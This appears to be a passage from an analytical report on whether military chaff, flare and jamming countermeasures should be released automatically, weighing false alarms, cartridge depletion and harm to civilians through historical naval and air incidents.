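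That air defence officer, Nick Batho, gave his own explanation in 2006. STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*, another writer's reworking of his statement, warns that his memory may have faded. In this account, he got back to the operations room before the missile struck and held back the chaff for two reasons. The ship had 48 chaff rockets, enough for only three defensive patterns of 16. More importantly, he expected bombs, because intelligence reports had wrongly stated that Argentina had not yet fitted Exocets to its aircraft. He also recalled many earlier reports of the same Argentine radar, all of which turned out to be British Sea Harriers.

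Two other ships, Coventry and Glasgow, detected the developing attack and fired chaff, according to *Our War*, a history on the HMS Coventry D118 website about Sheffield's sister ship. Nothing in that history suggests an automatic release, so the crews probably started the response themselves. If so, a few minutes were enough for crews whose receivers worked and who believed the readings.

### USS Stark

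Stark had even more warning. The ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at it and killed 37 of its crew. An analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society, reconstructs the evening. An American radar aircraft reported the Mirage at about 20:00, when it was some 200 nautical miles from the ship. At 21:02, Stark's receivers detected the fighter's radar locking on to the ship for several seconds. The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05 and fired its first missile at 21:07, from 22.5 nautical miles. Its radar locked on again at about 21:08. The first missile hit at 21:09, and the second hit less than a minute later.

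The Navy's formal investigation, released in censored form (US Navy, 2018), found that the watch had tracked the fighter continuously but assumed it would fly past. The officer in charge of the ship's defence thought an attack was unlikely, although he knew that such aircraft could fire Exocet missiles. Nobody was at the weapons control position when the fighter began its attack run. The crew armed the chaff launchers only seconds before the first hit and left the Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun for shooting down missiles, on stand-by.

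Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if its crew had used its equipment properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. In a letter reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, admitted failings in the watch but blamed the loss mainly on radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised".

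The evidence partly supports both men. The U.S. Naval Institute's analysis reports that neither operator of the warning receiver saw a missile warning on the screen. The receiver's threat library included the Exocet, but the entry may have been faulty or out of date. The main operator had also turned off the audible missile alarm because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. False alarms had therefore weakened the ship's warning system before the attack began.

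### Would automatic release have saved them?

Both ships' crews had minutes to respond, whereas a helicopter fired on from 3 km might run out of time. The crews lost those minutes because they doubted the warning or did not receive it. Automation would have removed the doubt, but the machine would have had the same faulty information.

If Sheffield's chaff launcher had responded only to her own receiver, it would have done nothing, because the satellite transmitter was drowning out the receiver. A launcher that also responded to Glasgow's warning could have fired in time. But if it had fired on the earlier reports too, it could have used up its three patterns on Sea Harriers before 4 May. After the attack, a Royal Navy staff minute catalogued as the Ministry of Defence's *Countermeasures to Exocet* covered chaff, jamming from helicopters, and the need for early warning, without which neither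 countermeasure would be much use.

Silencing the transmitter might have been a better task to automate on Sheffield. Batho expected the officer on watch to do this as soon as another ship reported the Argentine radar. A machine could have done it on every report, true or false. That would have restored the ship's own warning without firing a rocket, and a false report would only have interrupted a message.

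The attack on the Stark is a stronger case for automatic chaff. A launcher that fired whenever a fighter's radar locked on would have fired at 21:02, five minutes before the first missile launch, and that cloud might well have dispersed too soon to help. It would have fired again about a minute before the first impact. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, chaff could have been effective even that late because the cloud forms within seconds, and the casualties came from the second missile, which arrived at least 20 seconds after the first. But a launcher that waited for the receiver to identify an incoming missile might never have fired.

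Automatic release would have launched some chaff by mistake, since Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day and Iraq had mounted 330 similar missions in the previous nine months. But a mistaken launch would have done fairly little harm in the open Gulf. The gun was more dangerous. Brindel said that he kept it in manual so that it could not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in crowded waters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. Industry sources told reporters that its software could restrict it to objects moving at missile speed. The missiles may also have approached along the edge of the gun's blind zone, in which case the automatic setting would have helped only if the ship had turned. Whatever the right setting for the gun, a captain's worry about shooting down an airliner is no reason to keep chaff manual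 as well.

People can also prepare weapons and countermeasures early but wait to release them. Three days before the attack, an Iraqi Mirage approached another American ship, the destroyer USS Coontz. When the jet was 39 miles away, the crew asked it to identify itself. While they waited, they turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear and armed the chaff launcher. The fighter never turned towards them. These preparations had almost no downside, and they would have shortened any later response, whether a person or a machine started it.

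### How many wrong releases one saved aircraft is worth

A machine that acts on weak warnings will mostly respond to false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that in 100,000 flight hours opponents fire 10 missiles at a fleet of aircraft, and the warning systems raise 2,000 false alarms. Even if the systems detect 95 per cent of launches, they will raise an average of only 9.5 real alarms. The proportion of alarms that are real is then 9.5 ÷ 2,009.5, which is about 0.5 per cent, or roughly one in 210.

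Such an alarm can still be worth acting on. Suppose that each missile would certainly destroy an aircraft that did nothing, and that flares halve the chance of loss. Releasing flares at every alarm then saves 9.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 aircraft and causes 2,000 wrong releases. If *L* is the cost of a loss and *W* the average cost of a wrong release, automatic release pays when

4.75 × *L* > 2,000 × *W*, or *L* ÷ *W* > 421

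A commander who does not want to put a price on a crew can instead ask whether saving one aircraft and the people in it justifies about 420 wrong releases. That number also depends on how dangerous the missiles are. If four in ten would miss anyway, flares cut the chance of loss from 60 to 30 per cent, and the number of wrong releases per aircraft saved rises to about 700.

This calculation compares automatic release with no release at all. The usual alternative is consent mode, in which the crew must approve each release. Suppose the crew approves the flares in time for 40 per cent of real alarms and rejects 90 per cent of false ones. Compared with consent mode, automatic mode saves 2.85 more aircraft and adds 1,800 wrong releases, or about 630 for each extra aircraft saved. If the crew can reject only 10 per cent of false alarms, automatic mode adds 200 wrong releases, or about 70 for each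 extra aircraft saved. The case for consent therefore depends on whether the crew has information that helps them tell real alarms from false ones. A pilot with 2.5 seconds and no view of the launch point may have little beyond the alarm itself.

Averages can also hide how many wrong releases a more sensitive sensor setting adds for each extra aircraft it saves. Engineers can usually make a sensor detect more launches only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose a stricter setting detects 80 per cent of launches and gives only 200 false alarms. Releasing flares at every alarm then saves 4 aircraft, with 50 wrong releases for each. The more sensitive setting saves another 0.75 of an aircraft but causes another 1,800 wrong releases. That is 2,400 wrong releases for each additional aircraft saved, nearly six times that setting's overall average of 421, and a buyer who asks only for the highest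 detection rate will not see the difference.

### Dry ground and a hostile fighter

How much harm a wrong release does depends heavily on where it happens. Over open sea, little may be lost beyond the price of the cartridges. Over dry ground, a flare can start a fire that harms people uninvolved in the mission. Beside a hostile fighter, a release could look like the start of an attack. The share of alarms that are real also varies with location.

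The table applies the same test to four invented situations. In each, losing the aircraft and crew costs $50 million, and flares halve the chance of loss. Over dry ground, one wrong release in 100 starts a fire costing $20 million, so a wrong release costs $200,000 on average. Beside the fighter in peacetime, one wrong release in 1,000 leads to an exchange of fire costing $500 million, so the average is $500,000.

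| Situation | Alarms that are real | Cost of a wrong release | Loss ÷ wrong release | Ratio needed | Does automatic release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, wartime | 0.47% | $500 | 100,000 | 421 | Yes |
| Dry ground, wartime | 0.47% | $200,000 | 250 | 421 | No |
| Hostile fighter alongside, peacetime | 0.05% | $500,000 | 100 | about 4,000 | No |
| Hostile fighter attacking, wartime | 10% | $500 | 100,000 | 18 | Yes |

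The answer for dry ground could easily change. If one wrong release in 200 started a fire instead of one in 100, the ratio would rise to 500 and automatic release would be the better choice. A wet week could reduce the fire risk that much, so a commander needs to check the local fire danger as well as the map.

The two rows with a fighter differ in how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a wrong release could do. In peacetime the fighter almost certainly won't fire, so nearly every alarm is false, and releasing flares by mistake might start a fight that nobody had planned. Once the fighter is attacking, the alarm is much more likely to be real, and a wrong release does less harm because the fighting has already begun. An aircraft could pass through several of these situations in one flight, so a single setting chosen before take-off would be wrong for part of it. This is the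 reason for tying standing limits to place and circumstance.

### What is public about real false-alarm rates

All the rates above are invented because very little real data is public. The most informative public record concerns the US Army's Common Missile Warning System, whose sensors detect approaching heat-seeking missiles and release flares automatically. The available descriptions are consistent with a fixed program and give no sign that the system learns. *Electronic Warfare*, a 2000 report by the congressional audit office GAO, described the system as designed to detect missiles and start countermeasures more quickly and accurately than its predecessor. The full set of equipment, including a laser jammer, would cost about $1.6 million per helicopter.

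In late 2004 the Army tested the warning system with live missiles on a range in New Mexico, and over the following year it sent 68 aircraft equipped with the system to the Middle East and nearby combat zones. The system produced so many false alarms there that the Army stopped using it, according to *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures/Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. The Army allowed its use again after giving crews more training, and monitored it closely. The training may have helped crews operate the system, but the Army evidently did not expect it to fix the sensor, because it also rushed a software upgrade and adopted software tailored to current operations. The new software covered fewer threats.

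The episode shows that tests with real missiles can establish that a system detects launches but reveal little about how often it will raise false alarms in everyday use. It also suggests that a false-alarm rate measured in one region may not hold in another. By 2007 the test office, DOT&E, considered the system effective for operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, but its *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures / Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)* reported substantial limitations elsewhere. The office's fuller report to Congress was classified.

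By 2010 the Army had the system on 1,097 aircraft. That year's report, DOT&E's *ATIRCM QRC/CMWS*, put its reliability at 1,155 hours, against a requirement of 423. Reliability normally measures how long equipment runs before it fails, so a sensor could work for 1,155 hours without a fault and still raise a false alarm in every one of them. None of the three reports gives a false-alarm rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Army's system passes the test of 421 wrong releases or fails it badly. A commander with access to the classified figures should ask for the number of false alarms per flight hour in the region and season of the planned mission, and for the number of real launches there.

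### Running out of cartridges

Each wrong release also leaves the aircraft with fewer cartridges for a real missile. The threshold of 421 doesn't account for this because it gives every wrong release the same weight. A dispenser with 60 cartridges that uses four per response can respond 15 times. With one false alarm every 20 minutes, an automatic dispenser is empty after 5 hours, even if nobody has fired at the aircraft.

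That alarm rate is far worse than the one in the earlier example, where false alarms came once in 50 hours and a full dispenser would have lasted 750 hours. Depletion is therefore a serious problem mainly for a sensor in an environment it handles badly. False alarms also do not arrive at even intervals. If they come at random, averaging three an hour, about 4 per cent of three-hour flights and 23 per cent of four-hour flights will use up all 15 responses. A city or an industrial site that sets off the sensor repeatedly could empty the dispenser much sooner.

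An unnecessary release does more harm as the dispenser empties. It does little harm when the dispenser is full, but when only four cartridges remain, it leaves the aircraft defenceless on the way home. Batho faced a version of this problem. He had three chaff patterns and believed most alarms were false, so his reluctance to fire was not absurd. His mistake about the threat did more damage than the way he weighed his limited chaff against the chance of a false alarm.

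False alarms use up cartridges and can also disrupt other work. The *Flight Diary of Events* kept by the helicopter crew of HMS Broadsword, a British frigate in the Falklands War, records that on 8 May 1982 a flock of birds approaching the force drew gunfire and chaff and sent crews to action stations. People probably started these responses, since the diary mentions no automatic system. The ship launched a helicopter twice but tended to recall it whenever the level of alert rose, so the helicopter could not do its job. Ten days later, somebody in the ship's flight mistook a survey ship's signal for the Argentine attack radar, and the report alarmed half the fleet.

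### Opponents who cause false alarms on purpose

Those false alarms were accidental, but an opponent who knew that a machine answered every alarm might cause them deliberately by imitating a threat well enough to trigger the alarm. This would be worthwhile whenever the imitation cost less than the response. In the example above, 15 successful imitations would empty the dispenser, and the opponent could then fire a real missile. Each response would also let the opponent observe how the aircraft defends itself. This danger is inferred from how automatic systems work, not from a documented pattern of attacks on missile warning systems.

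Deliberate false alarms make calculations based on average rates less reliable. If opponents added 8,000 of them to the 2,000 accidental ones, the ratio needed would rise from 421 to about 2,100. But opponents would concentrate them on the aircraft they meant to attack, shortly before the attack, rather than spread them evenly over 100,000 hours. A rate measured over a quiet year could therefore be badly misleading when the attack came. The same tactic works against people, who may begin to ignore the alarm or switch it off, as Stark's operator did even though no enemy was trying to cause this.

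The obvious defences have drawbacks. Requiring a second type of sensor to confirm the warning makes imitation harder, but confirmation takes up part of the time available to respond, which may be only a few seconds. Limiting the number of automatic releases per hour saves cartridges, but an opponent who guesses the limit can provoke that many releases and then fire. A reserve that only the crew can release is harder to exhaust in this way. If the machine may release 44 of the 60 cartridges, the crew keeps 16, enough for four responses on the flight home, though it will start them more slowly than the machine would.

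## Estimating harm to civilians and friendly forces

Countermeasures can harm civilians and friendly forces in four ways. A missile diverted from one ship or aircraft may hit another. A friendly weapon may react to chaff or a false signal as though it came from an enemy. A jammer may interfere with civil and friendly receivers as well as the hostile radar. Chaff and flares fall on whatever is below, and flares that are still burning can start fires. False alarms are so common that they probably cause most of the interference and fires. But only a real missile can be diverted into someone else, as happened with Atlantic Conveyor, so a commander who counts only the harm from false alarms will leave out that risk.

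### The loss of Atlantic Conveyor

Atlantic Conveyor was a 212-metre British container ship that the Ministry of Defence requisitioned for the Falklands War. She carried helicopters, stores and materials for a forward airstrip. She sailed without chaff or any other defence against missiles because the ministry did not class her as a high-value ship and because the legality of arming civilian vessels was disputed.

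On 25 May 1982, three weeks after the attack on HMS Sheffield, Atlantic Conveyor was with the British carrier group east of the islands when two Argentine Navy jets approached at low level. The official despatch on the campaign, printed in the London Gazette (1982), records that the force had only a brief warning, an hour before sunset, and that ships took countermeasures. Two Exocets hit Atlantic Conveyor and started fires that spread quickly, and the crew abandoned her an hour after the attack. Twelve men died: three naval ratings and nine Merchant Navy officers and men, including her master, Captain Ian North. (Some later counts list three of the nine separately, as members of the Royal Fleet Auxiliary.) She sank under tow on 28 May. The fire also destroyed ten helicopters, and British troops had to cross the island on foot.

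The following April, the MP Tam Dalyell asked how British ships had deflected missiles aimed at the carrier HMS Hermes, as an admiral had reportedly told journalists in New York. The minister replied that the ships took standard measures, including chaff, and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" but locked on to Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). He did not confirm that Hermes was the target, or say outright that the chaff had sent the missiles towards Atlantic Conveyor.

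Those two points are still open to argument. A caption on *Falklands War 1982 Photoss*, a page from a website about the frigate HMS Ambuscade, suggests that her chaff "may have diverted the missile" towards the merchant ship. A fuller reconstruction, on a website also called *Atlantic Conveyor*, draws on research by Gordon Brooks, who plotted the positions of the ships and missiles and consulted surviving commanders. In this version, the pilots saw one small ship with two large ones behind it, and correctly picked Hermes as the largest. Ambuscade and Hermes both fired chaff, which a strong wind carried north-east. The missiles may have followed the chaff at first, but they passed astern of Ambuscade and searched again. By then Hermes had turned bow-on, which reduced her radar echo, while Atlantic Conveyor was almost side-on. Witnesses on Hermes's bridge saw the missiles head for her bows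 and then veer away.

Atlantic Conveyor was side-on to the missiles because of a turn that Hermes ordered. The missiles approached from a bearing of 310°, so they were travelling on a course of about 130°. On that same course, the ship would have shown them only her stern, which was 28 metres wide. She was steering 170° when the warning came, so a 40° turn to port would have been enough. Hermes instead told her to turn to port onto 040°, which took her past 130° and would expose her full 212-metre length.

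Brooks considered four explanations for the order. Hermes may have meant to hide the merchant ship among drifting chaff, or to move her out of the area the missiles would search, but the merchant ship had no time to get far in the new direction before the missiles arrived. Somebody may instead have deliberately used her as a spare target. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the force, had written that he would rather lose a big merchant ship than a carrier, but he told Brooks he would never have authorised such a turn and would have countermanded it. The remaining explanation is an accident, in which "port 40 degrees" became "port onto 040". This fits the numbers, though the reconstruction presents it only as a possibility. The official inquiry's evidence might settle the matter, but part of it remains secret. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* lists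 the witness statements filed under E to L as closed.

People probably fired the chaff, since nothing in these accounts suggests an automatic launcher, and people certainly gave the order to turn. An automatic launcher on Hermes would have fired the same chaff, perhaps a few seconds sooner. It would not have helped Atlantic Conveyor unless the system had also sent her the missiles' bearing. On this evidence, a fleet that automates chaff should also automate the warning to nearby ships. The warning takes almost no effort to send, and a false one only makes a ship turn unnecessarily.

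### Counting the missile's next target

The earlier test for automatic release set 4.75 saved aircraft against 2,000 wrong releases. A diverted missile reduces the benefit of each rescue. If it goes on to hit someone else with probability *d*, at a cost of *B*, the test becomes:

4.75 × (*L* − *d* × *B*) > 2,000 × *W*

The same reasoning applies to ships. Suppose a frigate with 200 people on board fires chaff near a ferry carrying 1,000, and a diverted missile has a one in four chance of hitting the ferry. Measured in people at risk, *L* − *d* × *B* is 200 − 250 = −50, so the chaff endangers more people than it protects, even if every alarm is real. If the chance falls to one in ten, the result is 200 − 100 = 100, and the chaff is worth firing, provided that false alarms do not do too much harm.

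The value of *d* depends on the wind and on each ship's position and heading, so it can change within minutes. A captain can lower it by keeping unprotected ships outside the likely search area, or by placing the chaff so that the missile passes through it into open water. Neither is easy in a crowded strait, so automatic chaff is harder to justify there than in the open Gulf waters where USS Stark was patrolling. For a heat-seeking missile fired at a lone aircraft, *d* is usually small because few other engines are nearby. It is larger near an airport, where airliners are taking off at full power.

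### Jarrett's gun and Missouri's chaff

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Jarrett's Phalanx, the same type of gun that Stark's captain had kept in manual mode, was in automatic mode. It fired at a cloud of Missouri's chaff and hit the battleship.

The official report, *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, is part of a U.S. Department of Defense investigation into troops' exposure to depleted uranium. It places Jarrett two to three miles off Missouri's port side. During an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile, Missouri fired chaff, and "for some reason" Jarrett's gun malfunctioned and fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit Missouri. Most bounced off and left dents, but one went through thin metal and across a guest berth. Nobody was hurt,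 and the Navy never recovered that round.

Other accounts seem to contradict this. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, Jarrett did not fire at the Silkworm, because it was out of her gun's range. But the article describes two alarms that day. The Silkworm attack came at 04:52, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down. That afternoon, after Gloucester had left, another British destroyer mistook smoke from a fire ashore for a missile and gave a warning. Missouri released chaff, which fell between her and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it and fired.

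If this sequence is right, the official report merged two events. The sequence would also explain why *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a ship history from Naval History and Heritage Command, describes the dawn attack in detail but does not mention the gun. A Navy account of the war in the U.S. Department of Defense archive does not mention it either. These omissions are weak evidence, since official histories may leave out an embarrassing incident, but The War Zone's version is more detailed and explains more of the disagreement.

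The official report establishes that the gun was in automatic mode, that it fired at a friendly ship's chaff, and that rounds hit Missouri. It does not establish when this happened, and the number of hits is one officer's estimate. It also gives no technical evidence that the gun malfunctioned. Whether it did matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a similar gun, because a broken part would endanger one ship until somebody repaired it. If the gun was instead working as its designers intended and its program accepted chaff as a target, every ship with the same software had the same problem. In either case a fixed program started the firing, and nothing suggests that a learning system was involved. The crew of Missouri probably released the chaff themselves, since none of the accounts mentions automatic release.

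According to The War Zone, Missouri's own four Phalanx guns were also in automatic mode that morning but did not fire, even though the ship was releasing countermeasures. The danger may therefore have depended on where the chaff was relative to the gun, and a test with one ship could easily miss that danger.

Each step in the afternoon sequence looks reasonable on its own. A lookout reported smoke, a ship under threat released chaff, and a gun fired at an unexpected radar echo, but no missile was in the air. The chaff and the gun could each have passed a separate safety review, because the hazard lay in using them together. If Missouri's chaff had also been automatic, a false reading from her sensors could have led the gun to fire at her without anyone making a decision.

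One remedy is to stop the gun from firing towards friendly ships. Missouri was about 270 metres long, so at 4 km she filled less than 4° of Jarrett's horizon. Blocking 10° to leave a margin would have closed off under 3 per cent of the full circle around the gun. But the blocked sector has to move whenever either ship does, and a missile might come from that direction. Ships can also warn each other automatically when they release chaff, so that the gun's software or crew can allow for the possibility that a new echo in that place is chaff.

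### How far a transmission reaches

Chaff and missiles affect a limited area. A jamming signal can reach receivers hundreds of kilometres away, and the people who start it have no direct way to see whom it affects. The curve of the Earth sets an outer limit. For two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂, in metres, the line of sight in kilometres is about:

4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

The factor of 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly and so carries them a little beyond the visible horizon.

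| Transmitter | Receiver | Line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at 9,000 m | Airliner at 9,000 m | about 780 km |
| Aircraft at 9,000 m | Ground radar on a 10 m mast | about 400 km |
| Helicopter at 100 m | Airliner at 9,000 m | about 430 km |
| Helicopter at 100 m | Ground radar on a 10 m mast | about 54 km |
| Ship's antenna at 25 m | Airliner at 9,000 m | about 410 km |

A circle with a radius of 780 km covers about 1.9 million square kilometres, more than five times the area of Germany. Flying low protects receivers on the ground much better than it protects airliners. A helicopter crew hidden from a radar 60 km away may still have a line of sight to airliners over several countries.

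A jammer reaches only as far as the horizon or the distance at which its signal becomes too weak to disturb the receiver, whichever is shorter. Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB means ten times the power. Because received power falls with the square of distance, 20 dB more power, or a hundred times as much, gives ten times the range. Suppose a jammer can just disturb a receiver at 30 km. With 20 dB more power it can do so at 300 km. With another 20 dB it could do so at 3,000 km, but between two aircraft at 9,000 metres the horizon limits this to 780 km.

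If its antenna sends 20 dB less power sideways than forwards, a jammer that reaches 300 km ahead reaches only 30 km to the side. A receiver that is 20 dB more sensitive is disrupted at ten times the distance. Planners therefore need a separate range for each type of receiver and each direction. The receiver must also be tuned to or near the jammer's frequency, unless the signal is strong enough to overload it. Military radars share parts of the spectrum with civil equipment, including airliners' weather radars and ships' navigation radars, so a jammer aimed at a missile battery may also disrupt civil receivers.

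The receivers closest to a jammer are often friendly. Sheffield's own satellite transmitter interfered with the ship's warning equipment. Similarly, an automatic jammer responding to one missile radar could keep its own aircraft's warning equipment from detecting a second by drowning out that radar's signal.

### False collision alerts and lost satellite navigation

On 1 March 2025, several airliners approaching Reagan National Airport, near Washington, received alerts about nearby aircraft that did not exist. An airliner's collision-avoidance system transmits a radio signal and locates other aircraft from their automatic replies, so a signal from another transmitter that resembles a reply may trigger a false alert. Later that month, Senator Ted Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment, although the Federal Aviation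 Administration had warned them about interference. Cruz was relaying what officials had told him, and his statement is not a technical finding. By his account, people had planned the tests, so this is not a known case of a machine transmitting on its own.

A false alert is more dangerous than a blank screen, because the crew may act on it. The collision-avoidance system can issue an instruction to climb or descend at once, and near a busy airport, following it could move the plane towards a real aircraft. A month before the Washington alerts, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. Repeated false alerts could also lead pilots to doubt true ones, as happened on Stark.

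Satellite navigation is easy to disturb because the signals are weak when they arrive. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, so a transmitter 200 km from an airliner is a hundred times closer, and for the same power its signal arrives 10,000 times stronger. Jamming makes the receiver lose its position. Spoofing, a form of deception, makes the receiver report a false position, and can also disrupt the aircraft's clock and set off false warnings of high ground. Some of these faults continue after the aircraft has left the affected area.

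The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported in 2025 that losses of satellite signals had risen by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Governments around the Baltic told the UN's civil aviation agency that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025. In April, it affected more than a quarter of the region's flights. Most of the affected flights landed safely, because airliners have other ways to navigate. These totals do not show who or what started each transmission. Much of the interference continues for hours or days, which looks more like the result of a standing order than a machine's response to a single threat.

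An automatic system could still add to it. In a hypothetical case, a base's jammer blocks satellite navigation for 5 minutes whenever a sensor reports a drone. At any moment 20 airliners are within range, and another 40 enter the area every hour. Each alarm then affects the 20 already there and about 3 that arrive during the jamming. Ten false alarms a day would disturb about 230 flights. Cutting the transmission from 5 minutes to 1 would only reduce this to about 207, because most of the affected aircraft were in the area from the start, though a shorter interruption may do each of them less harm. Reducing the power or the number of false alarms would help more. Halving the range, for example, cuts the area to a quarter, and the number of airliners in it too if traffic is spread evenly.

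The same calculation gives a low estimate of harm for most self-protection jamming on aircraft, because it usually lasts seconds, points at a particular radar and doesn't need to jam the frequencies that satellites use. A planner should still check this for the specific equipment instead of relying on the label "self-protection".

### Chaff and flares on the ground

Chaff fibres are so light that they can stay in the air for hours. If they fall at 0.3 metres per second from 6,000 metres, they take about five and a half hours to reach the ground. An average wind of 20 metres per second would carry them about 400 km in that time. The cloud grows larger and thinner as it drifts. In December 2018, chaff that a military transport crew had released during training appeared on American weather radars as a band of storms over southern Illinois, Indiana and Kentucky, although there were no storms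 that day. Forecasters worked out what it was, but an air traffic controller who saw a similar echo across an approach route would have less time to investigate.

The U.S. Navy's training chaff reduces this problem in exercises. It does not help in combat, where chaff has to work against the opponent's radars, some of which may use similar frequencies.

Most chaff also has a metal coating that conducts electricity, so a dense clump on a power line or substation can short-circuit the insulators. In 1985, chaff from a Navy exercise off California drifted ashore and cut off electricity to tens of thousands of customers in San Diego. Such accidents seem to be rare, because the fibres have usually scattered by the time they land. The risk is higher when an aircraft releases chaff low and upwind of a substation, or when a cartridge fails and the bundle falls in one piece.

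Flares cause damage closer to where they are released. In May 2007, an F-16 of the New Jersey Air National Guard dropped a flare during training at the Warren Grove range, starting a forest fire that burned about 17,000 acres, destroyed several homes and forced thousands of people to leave. The pilot released the flare, so the case is not evidence about the reliability of automatic dispensers, but a flare released automatically would burn the same way.

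Height is the main protection against a flare reaching the ground while it is still burning. A flare that burns for 5 seconds and starts with no downward speed falls at most about 120 metres while alight (½ × 9.8 × 5²). If the aircraft is diving at 50 metres per second, the flare falls another 250 metres in that time, or about 370 in total. Air resistance shortens both distances. A flare that ignites late or burns longer than expected falls further before it goes out, and rising ground reduces the height available. In hilly country, a dispenser's minimum release height should therefore be measured from the ground, not sea level.

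Helicopters fly low to avoid radar, which brings them close to people carrying small heat-seeking missiles. Automatic flares are therefore most valuable at heights from which a flare can reach the ground still burning. A strict minimum height for releasing them would switch the defence off where the crew needed it most. Deciding whether to allow automatic release is hardest over a town, because the missile, the flares and a crashing helicopter could all land on residents.

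### What to map before allowing automatic release

The people who set the standing limits need the following information for the place, season and hours of the mission. Much of it goes out of date within a day, and the positions of ships and aircraft within minutes, so each item needs someone responsible for updating it.

- Ships and aircraft that a diverted missile could find, especially those without countermeasures. For ships, include the heading, the number of people on board and a tested way to send them the missile's bearing.
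- Friendly weapons that can fire automatically, the directions they cover, and where chaff would drift in relation to them. Whoever approves the chaff should know the settings of the guns nearby.
- Civil receivers within line of sight of the transmitter, at the greatest height it will reach. These include airliners, airport approach equipment, weather and traffic radars, and ships' navigation radars. Work out the reach for each type, and check with a lawyer whether the interference is permitted.
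- Friendly receivers that use the same frequencies, starting with those on the platform itself.
- The ground under the route, with its height, recent rainfall, vegetation, housing and fuel stores. Mark where a flare could land while still burning, including after a steep dive.
- Power lines, substations and radars downwind of any likely chaff release. The wind at the release height may differ from the wind at the surface.
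- Foreign patrol aircraft and ships, whose crews might take flares or chaff released beside them for an attack.
- The limit that follows from each hazard. A fire risk may justify blocking flares without blocking chaff, and a nearby airport may rule out one frequency band but leave the others available.
- Any part of the route that nobody has checked. If there is time for an operator to decide, use consent mode there until somebody has.

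## Judging how an adversary will read an automatic response

When noise fills a radar's screen, the crew cannot tell why they are being jammed. The jamming may be meant to protect an aircraft from a missile they might fire, or to hide bombers on their way to destroy the radar. The American-led air campaign against Iraq in January 1991 opened with jamming, decoys and strikes on radar sites, so air defence officers have good reason to fear an attack. For the first few seconds, self-defence and the start of an attack can look the same, and an automatic system acts within those seconds.

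Strategists classify escalation by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a government wants its opponent to see an act as a step towards fighting. It is inadvertent when somebody acts on purpose but doesn't expect the opponent to see the act that way, and accidental when nobody intended the act at all. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, also lists catalytic escalation, in which a third party draws two others into a conflict.

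A false alarm that starts a jammer beside a foreign warship could cause accidental escalation. Better sensors would make that rarer, but they would not reduce inadvertent escalation. A jammer that correctly identifies a missile radar and works as designed can still alarm a radar crew who were only trying to identify a passing aircraft. Testers who count only malfunctions will miss this danger.

### Flares and chaff near patrol aircraft

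The best public evidence of how governments react comes from cases in which Chinese fighters released chaff and flares during peacetime encounters with other countries' aircraft. None of the official statements described here mentions an automatic release. The fighters had approached aircraft that had not fired at them, so their pilots probably released the chaff and flares by hand.

On 26 May 2022, a Chinese J-16 fighter intercepted an Australian P-8 maritime patrol aircraft over the South China Sea and made what the Australian Department of Defence (2022) called a dangerous manoeuvre. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the fighter flew very close in front of the P-8 and released a bundle of chaff, and that pieces of aluminium went into the engine, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. China's defence ministry replied that the P-8 had approached the airspace over the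 Paracel Islands, which China controls and others claim, despite repeated warnings.

Two years later, on 4 May 2024, a Chinese fighter released flares across the path of a helicopter from HMAS Hobart (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The ship was in the Yellow Sea helping to enforce UN sanctions on North Korea. Marles put the flares about 300 metres ahead of the helicopter and 60 metres above it, according to Business Insider. A helicopter flying at 70 metres per second covers 300 metres in about 4 seconds, and a flare that starts with no downward speed needs at least 3.5 seconds to fall 60 metres. On those figures, a helicopter that held its course could have flown into the flares. China said that the helicopter had flown close to its airspace as a provocation and that its forces had acted to warn it off.

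*The Yellow Sea flare incident* (Bell and Collinson, 2024) correctly predicted in its subtitle that more such incidents would follow. In February 2025 a J-16 released flares near another Australian P-8 (Rahmat, *Canberra lodges concerns after Chinese J-16 releases flares near Australian P-8A*). On 19 October 2025 a Su-35 fighter did the same, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), which reported no injuries or damage. China said the Australian aircraft had "illegally intruded" over the Paracels and that its own forces had taken "effective countermeasures" (TRT World, *China raises 'stern protest' after mid-air confrontation with Australian military plane*). In that statement, "countermeasures" meant driving an aircraft away, since China did not claim that anyone had fired a missile.

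Other countries have reported similar treatment. In December 2025, a Chinese aircraft released flares at a Philippine patrol aircraft, and on 29 December a J-16 released them at a Taiwanese F-16. *Chinese Fighters Flew Risky Maneuvers Near Taiwan Jets* (Newsmax, 2026) attributes both accounts to unnamed sources quoted by the Financial Times. *China fires flares at unarmed PCG aircraft over Kalayaan* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Philippine Coast Guard accused Chinese forces of firing several flares towards one of its unarmed aircraft.

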